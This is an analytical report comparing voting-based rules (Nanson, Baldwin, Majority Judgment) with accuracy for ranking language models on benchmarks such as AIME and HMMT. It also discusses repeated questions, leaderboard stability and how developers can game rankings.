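Nanson's rule has the lowest tau-b of the three on AIME 2024 and HMMT, but tau-b penalizes ties harshly. A ranking with ties can't score 1 against one without them, even if it never puts a pair in the wrong order.

The limit follows from the formula. Suppose the accuracy order separates all n pairs, and another ranking separates only u of them but gets every one right. Then C = u and D = 0, so

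tau-b = u / √(n × u) = √(u / n).

The highest possible score is the square root of the share of pairs that the ranking separates. Suppose an elimination puts 20 models into tiers of 8, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1, from the bottom up. The four larger tiers contain 28, 10, 3 and 1 tied pairs, for a total of 42 out of 190. The ranking separates the other 148 pairs, so even if it orders all of them correctly, its score is the square root of 148/190, or 0.883.

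When every question ranks 20 models in the same order, the strict version of Nanson's rule gives tiers of 10, 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1. These tiers separate 134 pairs of models, so the rule can score at most 0.840 against accuracy. It would reach that limit if accuracy ranked the models in the same order, in which case Baldwin's rule would score 1.

The scores for Nanson's rule on the real contests are not far from these limits. Its 0.798 on AIME 2024 would mean about 19 reversed pairs in a ranking without ties, about seven with tiers of 8, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and only three or four with tiers of 10, 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Hariri and colleagues don't break the figure down this way, so the number of real disagreements is uncertain, but it is probably much smaller than a comparison with Majority Judgment's 0.842 suggests.

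The results for Baldwin's rule support this reading. On the 120 pooled questions, with averaged places for ties, Baldwin's rule had an average agreement of 0.956 with the other methods, the same as a single Borda count and just below accuracy at 0.962. Nanson's rule had 0.856. The two rules differ only in how many models they remove per round, so the gap of 0.1 has to come from Nanson's rule removing many models at once. Some of the gap could be actual reversals, since the two rules can order models differently when there is a cycle, but ties alone would produce a gap of about this size.

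An evaluator could compare Nanson's rule with accuracy fairly by counting reversed pairs and tied pairs separately, or by grouping the accuracy order into tiers of the same sizes as Nanson's before computing tau-b. Running Nanson's rule once for each place in the ranking would prevent most of the ties.

### One trial instead of 80

Few evaluators can run 80 trials, so Hariri and colleagues also asked how well a ranking from one trial predicts a ranking from all of them. They took one trial per question, ranked the models, and repeated this for each of the 80 trials. They compared each ranking with the accuracy order over all 80 trials and with the same method's ranking from all 80. They call the second comparison self-consistency. The table gives average tau-b on the 120 pooled questions.

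| Rule, using one trial | Against accuracy over 80 trials | Against the same rule over 80 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.865 | 0.865 |
| Baldwin, averaged places | 0.865 | 0.866 |
| Majority Judgment | 0.865 | between 0.81 and 0.86 |
| Nanson, averaged places | 0.807 | 0.892 |
| Nanson, worst place | 0.783 | 0.867 |

The first three entries in the middle column are equal because Baldwin's rule and Majority Judgment reduce to accuracy when each question has a single trial. If there were no ties, 0.865 would mean that one run through 120 questions puts about 13 of the 190 model pairs in the wrong order.

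One trial is less reliable on a single contest of 30 questions. On HMMT, accuracy, Baldwin's rule and Majority Judgment all had the same figure, 0.790. Hariri and colleagues' results for a related method imply about 0.76 on AIME 2024, 0.79 on AIME 2025 and 0.81 on BrUMO.

In the last column, Majority Judgment's ranking from one trial predicts the final accuracy order better than it predicts the rule's own final order. This makes sense because the rule begins to differ from accuracy only with more trials.

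Nanson's rule has the highest self-consistency of all the methods in the study and one of the lowest agreements with accuracy. Hariri and colleagues note this contrast but don't explain it. Tiers are probably the reason for both results.

Suppose the accuracy order from one trial differs from the order over 80 trials only because some neighbouring models have swapped places. Tiers of 8, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1 allow eight separate swaps within them. Four are in the largest tier, two in the next, and one in each of the tiers of three and two. If all eight happen, the two accuracy orders agree at 1 − 16/190 = 0.916. The tiers don't change, so a rule that reports only the tiers scores 1 when its one-trial ranking is compared with its own 80-trial ranking, but it can't score above 0.883 against the full accuracy order.

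Nanson's rule gets its stability by leaving many close calls undecided, which could be sensible with noisy data. But its tiers depend on where the average Borda score falls, not on which models the data can separate. Two nearly equal models can therefore land in different tiers, while two very different ones share the bottom tier. A rule that put one clear leader first and tied all the other models for last would be more repeatable than Nanson's rule but much less useful.

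Hariri and colleagues also checked whether the single-trial results depend on which models take part. They drew 1,000 random subsets of 5, 10 and 15 models for each contest and repeated the comparison. For accuracy, average agreement barely changed with subset size, ranging from 0.788 to 0.790 on HMMT and from 0.863 to 0.866 on the pooled questions. The same holds for Majority Judgment and for Baldwin's rule with averaged places. Agreement varied much more among small subsets, with a standard deviation on HMMT of 0.114 for five models and 0.033 for fifteen. A leaderboard of five models can therefore look far more or less reliable than one with a different five.

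### Baldwin's rule on language-understanding leaderboards

An earlier study, *VOTE'N'RANK* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022), used whole tasks as voters. It re-ranked the public leaderboards of GLUE and SuperGLUE, which test language understanding, and VALUE, which tests systems on video with text. The leaderboards had 30, 22 and 7 entries respectively, each including one human baseline. Of the three rules in this report, *VOTE'N'RANK* includes only Baldwin's, and it used that rule to pick winners but not to produce full rankings.

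On GLUE, the system with the highest average score also beat each of the other 29 head to head, so Baldwin's rule had to choose it. The VALUE comparison excluded the human baseline because it lacked scores on many tasks. One of the remaining systems came first on nine of the eleven tasks, and every rule again agreed on the winner.

SuperGLUE was the only one of the three benchmarks on which Baldwin's rule and averaging gave different results. ERNIE had the highest average, and the human baseline came fourth. No entry beat either of them head to head, and they tied with each other, so there was no Condorcet winner. Baldwin's rule and the maximin rule, which compares entries by their worst head-to-head defeat, both ranked the two level. Counting only first places put the human baseline ahead. Reports that machines had overtaken people on this benchmark therefore depended partly on the choice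 of ranking rule.

The results also depended on how much each task counted. Rofin and colleagues examined which systems could become unbeaten head to head if an evaluator could choose the task weights. On SuperGLUE, 10 of the 22 entries could. T5, for example, is unbeaten if two reading tasks, BoolQ and MultiRC, each get half the weight and the other tasks get none. Nanson's and Baldwin's rules pick the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, so an evaluator who uses them can also influence which system wins by choosing the weights. When the voters are questions, writing more questions of one type has the same effect as giving that type more weight.

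Two further tests did not include Baldwin's rule but are relevant to it. In one, Rofin and colleagues started with two systems chosen at random, added the others one at a time, and counted how often the order of the original two changed. They averaged the results over 50 runs.

| Rule | Changes on GLUE | Changes on SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0 | 0 |
| Copeland | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Maximin | 2.9 | 1.1 |
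| Borda | 8.0 | 5.4 |

Copeland's rule ranks each system by the number of rivals it beats minus the number that beat it. Under the Borda count, more than a quarter of the newcomers, 28 on GLUE and 20 on SuperGLUE, changed the order of two other systems whose own results had stayed the same. Baldwin's rule could do better or worse than a single Borda count, though a newcomer that it removes first does not affect the order of the rest.

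In the other test, Rofin and colleagues deleted scores at random and checked whether the top seven systems stayed in the same order. They filled the gaps with medians for the averages, while Copeland's rule and maximin compared two systems only on tasks where both had a score. Copeland's rule was the most stable on GLUE and SuperGLUE. On VALUE, it was about as stable as the averages. Maximin was the least stable there because the systems were so close together that it gave several of them nearly the same score.

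Rofin and colleagues treat Baldwin's rule as unable to handle missing scores. But both elimination rules can handle them if, when two models are compared, each gets half a point on any question where either has no grade. Each pair still shares one point per question, so the proof that a Condorcet winner survives still holds. The drawback is that a model with many missing grades moves towards the average Borda score, which is the cutoff for elimination under Nanson's rule.

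Some voting rules also produced many ties in the full rankings in *VOTE'N'RANK*. On GLUE, maximin left 21 of the 30 entries tied with at least one other, Copeland's rule left 6 and the Borda count left none. The correlations that Rofin and colleagues report between these rankings and the average are hard to use. The arithmetic and geometric means of the GLUE scores give the same top seven systems, but the reported correlation between the two rankings is only 0.56, which would require them to order the remaining systems very differently.

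### What these tests leave open

Hariri and colleagues used mathematics problems with a single correct answer. They also graded answers on a finer scale, for example by giving some credit for a properly formatted answer, but they applied only a Bayesian average to those grades, not the voting rules. This limitation matters most for Majority Judgment, because the argument for a median is stronger when human or automatic judges grade essays in words, a case neither study tests.

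In September 2026 the Scorio project released results on GPQA, a collection of difficult science questions, alongside its mathematics data. Anyone could run the three rules on these results.

Thirty questions are also very few. Each question is more than 3% of the votes, and two models can easily be one question apart in a head-to-head count. The *Scorio.jl* simulation, which had 500 tasks, suggests how much adding questions helps. Hariri and colleagues found that ranking the simulated models by accuracy from a single trial agreed with the true order at 0.979, compared with 0.865 for the 120 real questions. Real models may be harder to separate than simulated ones, so the number of questions may not explain all of the difference.

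In the mathematics data, the row for gpt-oss-20b at low effort also looks odd. Its AIME 2025 scores ranged from 27% to 80% across runs, with a standard deviation of 14.5 percentage points. If the 30 questions in a run were independent, the standard deviation for a model with that average could not be much above 9 points. Something other than chance must have differed between runs, perhaps a setting. This affects at most 19 of the 190 pairs, but the problem does not show in the grade table, which records only the number of correct trials and not which run they came from.

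Researchers also use voting to choose among the answers of a single model. *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models* (2025) has a model list several possible answers in order of preference each time it responds, and then combines the lists. The responses are the voters and the answers are the candidates. The study compares instant-runoff voting, the Borda count and a rule that scores each answer by the reciprocal of its rank. Baldwin's rule would be a natural addition, since it combines the elimination rounds of instant-runoff voting with Borda scoring.

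## What voting principles mean when the voter is a question

Many principles of voting theory exist to protect voters. Each citizen gets one vote because citizens are equals, and nobody should get a worse result by voting. A mathematics problem has no right to equal treatment and no stake in the result. A voting principle may still be worth keeping on a benchmark, but it needs a different justification.

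### Why tasks might count as votes

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) proposes treating every task as a voter that ranks the systems under test. Its argument starts with an imagined pentathlon of unrelated sports: archery, basketball, cycling, synchronised swimming and tennis. It makes no sense to add cycling times to baskets scored, but each event still produces an order of finish, and a voting rule can combine the orders.

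Their main test used eight game-playing systems on 54 Atari games, each with its own scoring. In the skiing game, every system scored below −10,000, far outside the range of the other games. Nash averaging, a rival method, weights tasks as if an opponent had picked the ones that are worst for the systems. On the raw scores, that opponent would pick only skiing. Even after Lanctot and colleagues rescaled the scores, the method used four of the 54 games and tied four systems for first place. Nine voting methods used all 54 games without rescaling, and all nine ranked Rainbow first.

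The argument is much weaker for a grade table, because an evaluator can add up its counts. Lanctot and colleagues also concede that rankings discard the sizes of the scores, which may carry useful information. Discarding the sizes has less benefit on a benchmark of mathematics questions than on Atari.

A more basic objection is that a voter belongs to the group whose opinion matters, whereas a question usually stands in for many others that nobody wrote down. The 30 problems of AIME 2025, for example, are interesting because they indicate how a model would do on similar problems. On this view a benchmark is a sample, and a ranking rule should be judged by how well it describes the population the sample represents, not by how fairly it treats the questions.

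Majorities could still matter as evidence. Condorcet argued in 1785 that if each voter is independently more likely to be right than wrong about some fact, a large majority is almost certain to be right. His argument would apply to questions if each were a noisy measurement of one underlying ability. But one model may be better at geometry and another at combinatorics, in which case there is no single fact for the majority to be right about.

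### Equal votes and repeated questions

Equal treatment of voters is the easiest principle to give up. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) point out in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* that benchmarks have no inherent need for it. If someone adds five rewordings of one problem, a model that solves that problem gains six votes instead of one.

Weighting the questions is a simple remedy, and all the rules in this report can use weights. A pairwise count becomes the total weight of the questions on which one model is ahead, plus half the weight of the questions on which the two tie. Each pair of models then shares the total weight W instead of M points, so the average Borda score is W(q − 1)/2 and a Condorcet winner still survives every round. The weighted median is the grade at which the weights, added up from the lowest grade, reach half of W.

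Rofin and colleagues suggest sorting tasks into groups and weighting each task by one divided by the size of its group. In the A, B, C table, Q5, Q6 and Q7 have identical columns, and so do Q2 and Q3. An evaluator might find that some of these are the same problem in different words.

| Questions treated as one problem | Accuracy | Baldwin's rule | Majority Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | B, A, C | C, B, A |
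| Q5 to Q7 | A, C, B | A, then B and C tied | A, C, B |
| Q5 to Q7, and also Q2 and Q3 | A, C, B | A and B tied, then C | C, B, A |

With Q5 to Q7 merged, A comes first under every rule. B had been the Condorcet winner only because it won the same problem three times. If Q2 and Q3 are also merged, A loses a vote and the rules disagree again. In this small table, deciding which questions are copies matters as much as choosing the rule.

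Rofin and colleagues also offer a two-step version, which ranks the models within each group and then combines the groups' rankings. This can give a different result from weighting the questions. If X is ahead of Y on two questions in a group of three, weighting gives X two thirds of a vote and Y one third, but the two-step version gives X the whole vote. A model that wins most groups narrowly and loses the rest heavily can therefore finish ahead of a model that wins more of the weighted vote.

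Groups require a yes-or-no decision about which questions belong together. Berriaud and Wattenhofer allow for degrees of similarity instead. The evaluator chooses a measure of distance between tasks, and a formula then shares out the weight under several conditions:

- Every task gets some weight.
- Tasks that are nearly the same get nearly the same weight.
- A small change to a task changes the weights only slightly.
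- Adding a near-copy of a task takes weight only from the tasks close to it.

They leave the evaluator to choose a distance between questions, which is difficult. Similar wording is a poor guide, since changing one number can turn an easy problem into a hard one. Comparing the models' grades on two questions would catch such cases, but the weights would then depend on which models took part.

Lanctot and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They reject the principle that copying a task should change nothing, because evaluators would then have no way to give an important task more weight. Rejecting it seems unnecessary, since an evaluator can openly give an important task double weight and still merge accidental copies.

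Whether to correct for repeated questions depends on where the questions came from. If an evaluator draws questions at random from real requests, and a third of the requests concern unit conversion, then a third of the benchmark should too. Merging those questions would misrepresent the requests. In a benchmark written by hand, ten similar questions may be there only because that kind of question was easy to write.

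### Models that enter or leave

In an election, independence of irrelevant alternatives prevents a minor candidate from changing the result between two others. On a leaderboard, where developers often add and withdraw models, it means that these changes do not affect the order of the remaining models. A reader would reasonably expect this, since a new model does not change the answers that the existing models gave.

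*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) shows how the mean win rate breaks this expectation. Nine tasks rank three models. The order is X, Y, Z on four tasks; Y, Z, X on three; and Z, X, Y on two. X and Y tie with 10 Borda points each. A fourth model, W, is then added and finishes immediately behind Y on every task. Y gains nine points and X only six, so Y moves ahead, although X beats Y on six of the nine tasks.

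Nanson's and Baldwin's rules both keep X ahead of Y here, with or without W, because they remove Z and W before comparing the top two. Elimination doesn't always preserve the order, though, as the example with G, H and J showed. Under accuracy and Majority Judgment, adding a model never reorders the existing ones.

Zhang and Hardt also measured how large such changes could get. On eleven benchmarks that use win rates, they ranked the top fifth of the models and searched the rest for the additions that would change that ranking most. On more than half of the benchmarks, some model could move by at least half the length of the list. These are worst cases found by a deliberate search, so ordinary entries should change the ranking less.

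The search doesn't work on benchmarks that average scores, because adding new models can't reorder the old ones. For seven of those benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt replaced part of each task's answer key with random labels. This keeps the models in the same order on each task but shrinks the gaps between them. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks open-weight models on six very different tasks, the most damaging mixture of noise reversed 54% of the pairs of models. On GLUE, where the tasks agree more, it reversed 11%. Benchmarks whose tasks disagreed more tended to be less stable.

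Zhang and Hardt call the added noise an irrelevant change, which is debatable. In an average, shrinking the gaps between models on a task gives that task less weight, and weights ought to matter when tasks disagree. The elimination rules wouldn't react to the noise as long as it left every ranking of the models unchanged. Majority Judgment, which is stable against different changes, could react, because the noise would move a model's grade on one question past its grades on others.

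In a later reply, *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues dispute how much Arrow's theorem implies about benchmarks. They note that the theorem applies to rules that must handle every possible combination of rankings, and real rankings have more structure. If the models can be lined up so that each voter has a favourite and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction, majority comparisons never form a cycle. Adding a model also can't reorder the others as long as the pattern holds. In 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics on HELM, the rankings from all 57 subjects had this structure.

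Those tests used three to six metrics as voters. With a hundred questions, there are far more chances for one ranking to break the pattern, so few benchmarks would pass. The same paper shows that when a benchmark doesn't pass, adding a model can change the order of the others. On a world history test, adding the weaker model Llama-2 dropped Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth under average rank, behind two models it had previously beaten. Similar reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

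An evaluator only needs to check whether the pairwise counts contain a cycle, without working out the full structure. If there is no cycle, adding a model won't change the majority order of the existing ones, though it may change their tiers under Nanson's rule.

### Better answers and favourable questions

The usual justification for monotonicity still applies when the voters are questions. If a model solves one more trial and nothing else changes, it shouldn't fall in the ranking. This may matter more on a benchmark than in an election, because developers use rankings to decide which changes to keep. A team that fixes a bug and then drops from first place to second may well undo the fix.

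Accuracy and Majority Judgment always satisfy this principle. The elimination rules can violate it only when there is no Condorcet winner, so a developer can guard against such a reversal by checking the pairwise counts as well as the final ranking.

Participation changes more, becoming a condition on evidence when the voters are questions. Adding a question on which X does better than Y shouldn't move Y above X. Accuracy satisfies this condition because each new question changes the gap between two models by exactly the difference in their grades. The elimination rules can violate it with three or more models, and Majority Judgment can violate it with only two, as the example of P and Q showed.

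The earlier defence of the median, that a benchmark may be a faithful sample of some workload, partly applies here. If the new question was drawn at random, the fact that both P and Q do badly on it is evidence that hard questions are more common than they seemed from the first three. That favours Q, which had the better grades just below the old median. If an editor added the question to make the benchmark harder, Q's rise is just a side effect of that choice.

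Reinforcement, which Lanctot and colleagues call population consistency, applies to questions as it does to voters. In both cases, it conflicts with always electing a Condorcet winner when one exists.

Lanctot and colleagues avoid the conflict by giving up a definite winner. They favour maximal lotteries, which assign each model a probability, chosen so that no rival is expected to win more tasks than it loses against a model drawn at random from the lottery. A Condorcet winner gets probability 1, and models in a cycle share the probability. The method satisfies both principles, and near-copies of a model can't distort the result.

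Removing the winners and repeating the process gives a full ranking. On AgentBench, which tests 25 language models as agents on eight tasks, each of the top six places went to a single model, starting with GPT-4. The next level was split, with a probability of 0.56 for ChatGLM and 0.43 for text-bison-001. A leaderboard could use these probabilities to show where the order is clear and where it is circular, although readers might mistake them for measures of quality.

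### Is five out of ten the same grade on every question?

Majority Judgment assumes that all voters use the grades in the same way. Suppose most models score 9 or 10 on an easy question and 0 or 1 on a hard one, and a new model scores 5 on both. The new model earned the same number of points on each question, but whether those points amount to the same grade depends on what the grades are supposed to measure.

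The trial counts give the same estimate of the model's chance of a correct answer, about 50% on each question. Adding up such chances gives the expected number of correct answers, so trial counts form a common scale for estimating that number.

Five successes in ten trials is a poor result on an easy question and an outstanding one on a hard question, so the same count can represent different levels of merit. Balinski and Laraki's judges grade in words such as Good and Excellent, and a competent judge would take the difficulty into account before choosing one. Trial counts aren't adjusted for difficulty, so they fail the common-language test in the sense that Majority Judgment was designed for. Zhang and Hardt raise a related problem with averages. Even when two tasks have similar scales, progress may be easier on one, and an average then rewards work on the easier task.

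Subtracting each question's average across the models from its grades doesn't change the accuracy order, because every model loses the same total. But it changes the medians to 0 for A, +0.33 for B and −1.67 for C. Majority Judgment then gives the order B, A, C, the same as the elimination rules, instead of its original C, B, A.

With this adjustment, adding a model could reorder the others, because a question's average depends on which models took part. Majority Judgment would then lose one of its main advantages. Averaging over a fixed panel of reference models would avoid this, since adding or removing other models would not change the remaining models' adjusted grades. The choice of panel would still affect the order.

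Ranking the models within each question completely removes the effect of the question's difficulty, but it also discards the size of each lead. An evaluator who thinks removing the effect of difficulty matters more than keeping the size of the leads has a reason to use Nanson's or Baldwin's rule. When the grades are trial counts, discarding the size of the leads will often be a mistake, because a large lead on one question is less likely to be luck than a small one.

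### Strategy without strategic voters

Questions can't vote strategically, so the large part of voting theory that deals with strategic voting doesn't apply. Benchmark writers and model builders are the ones who can gain from the ranking.

A benchmark's designer can favour a model by choosing questions, and which questions work best depends on the rule. Adding questions on which the favourite is far ahead helps to move an average. Under the elimination rules a narrow lead works just as well, so the best choice is many questions of a type that the favourite reliably wins. Under Majority Judgment, even adding questions that every model solves can change the order. The influence is then hard to notice because such questions look harmless.

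The same problem arises in reverse when designers shorten benchmarks to save money. *Metritocracy* (2025) studies how to pick a small set of benchmarks that still represents the full collection. If a large enough group of the original benchmarks places a model near the top, the smaller set should reflect that. Under this condition, a shortened benchmark couldn't drop every question type on which a particular model does well.

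Developers can raise a model's rank more directly by training on the questions. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, compare this to bribing voters. Each task is a voter, and training on it moves the developer's model to the top of that voter's ranking while the other models keep their order. Finding the cheapest set of tasks is NP-hard under the Borda count. When every task costs the same to train on, though, they could calculate the smallest number of tasks a model would need on real leaderboards.

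One of their tests used BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks, with results for 4,507 models. The median model would have to train on 13 tasks to reach first place if the leaderboard averaged scores, 12 if it used medians or pairwise majorities, and 22 if it used the mean win rate. On MMLU, with 57 subjects and 22 models, the figures were 16 for the average and 44.5 for the mean win rate.

This is probably because, when scores are averaged, a perfect score on one task can put a model far enough ahead of the leader to make up for several weak tasks. A win rate limits the gain to first place on that task. The leader usually ranks near the top already, so the cheating model gains little on the leader from each task it cheats on.

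Nanson's and Baldwin's rules start from Borda scores, but they don't have this resistance. A model that is first on more than half of the questions beats every rival head to head, so both rules must rank it first, however badly it does on the rest. A model trained to come first on 13 of the 24 reasoning tasks, or 29 of the 57 MMLU subjects, would always win. Majority Judgment has a similar weakness, because a model with perfect grades on more than half of the questions has a median of N, which no rival can exceed.

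Gordienko and colleagues assume a monotonic rule, under which extra training on the questions can't hurt a model's ranking. Under Nanson's and Baldwin's rules it sometimes could, when there is a cycle. This risk is a weak safeguard against such training, because a model trained on enough questions becomes the Condorcet winner, and then there is no cycle at the top.

### Choosing which models to enter

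Developers also decide which models the public sees. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million comparisons and 243 models from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Some companies had tested many versions privately and published only the best. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Singh and colleagues also found that 205 models had quietly stopped appearing in comparisons, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired.

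Several of these researchers worked at Cohere, a company that competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this. They recommend that the site publish every score, limit private versions (to three at a time, for example), and list all retired models.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could use it. It also says that choosing the best version adds about 11 rating points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive. It still promised to mark some scores as provisional until a released model had 2,000 fresh votes.

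The same effect would arise on a benchmark of questions. In the data from Hariri and colleagues, LIMO-v2 averaged 61.9% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points between runs. If a developer ran 27 equally good versions once each and published only the best score, it could expect that score to be nearly 12 points too high, or about two standard deviations. With 80 trials for each version, the expected gain falls to about 1.3 points. Repeated trials protect well against this kind of luck under any ranking rule.

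LMArena's argument about fresh votes applies only partly here. New trials remove the luck of a particular run, but only new questions can correct for an advantage that a version has on these 30 questions. A developer who picks the best of 27 versions will tend to pick one with such an advantage.

Elimination gives developers another way to manipulate the ranking, because entering a model can change other models' places. In the five-question example, X lost under Nanson's rule but won once a near-copy of it was added. A developer could release such a copy openly without breaking any disclosure rule. If an evaluator uses either elimination rule, the list of models needs as much care as the list of questions, and it would be sensible to allow one entry per developer or to decide the list before seeing any results. Under accuracy and Majority Judgment, extra entries can help a developer only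 by giving it more chances to be lucky.

### What each rule estimates

More questions make each rule's result more stable, but the rules can still produce different rankings. Hariri and colleagues explain that this happens because ranking methods measure different properties of the population. Average accuracy depends only on how often each model succeeds, while pairwise methods also depend on whether two models succeed on the same questions.

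Imagine drawing questions at random, without limit, from the population behind a benchmark.

| Rule | What it approaches | Use that it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The model's average chance of solving a question | Many jobs of equal value, with one attempt at each |
| Nanson's and Baldwin's rules | For each pair of models, the share of questions on which one gets the higher grade | Finding the model that most often does better than each rival, especially when scores have no common unit |
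| Majority Judgment | The grade that the model reaches on at least half of the questions | Describing performance on a typical question |

The model that wins under these voting rules can be much less accurate on average. Suppose X solves 60% of questions on all ten trials and the rest on none, while Y solves every question on nine of ten trials. X beats Y on 60% of questions and has a median of 10 against Y's 9, so all three rules put X first. But a user who sends single requests gets a correct answer 90% of the time from Y and 60% of the time from X. Few users would prefer X unless they had a second model for the questions X can't solve.

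The pairwise quantity also depends on the number of trials per question. In the earlier example, where one model succeeds 90% of the time and the other 80%, the better model's share of questions, counting ties as half, rises from 55% with one trial to about 73% with ten and about 96% with 80, while its lead in average accuracy stays at ten points. Elimination rankings based on different numbers of trials may therefore not be comparable.

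Accuracy and Majority Judgment also give each model a score that a reader can quote without mentioning any other model. The elimination rules don't estimate such a score. If one model beats each rival on more than half of the population's questions, both rules will rank it first once the sample is large enough. If no model does, the ranking holds only for the models compared, however many questions are used.

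Pairwise shares and medians need different amounts of data. The standard error of a pairwise share over M questions is at most 0.5/√M, which is about 9 percentage points for 30 questions and 2.5 points for 400. A true share of 55% is therefore very hard to distinguish from an even split on a single mathematics contest. A median's precision depends on how many grades are close to it. If a model's grades are spread evenly from 0 to 10, its median over 100 questions has a standard error of about 0.5 trials, compared with about 0.3 for its mean. If few grades lie near the median, its error is much larger.

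The median is also only one point in the range of a model's grades. Someone who wants reliability may care more about the grade that a model reaches on 80% or 90% of questions. Balinski and Laraki's case for the median depends on voters who might manipulate the result. Questions cannot do this, so an evaluator can choose the point that suits the use.
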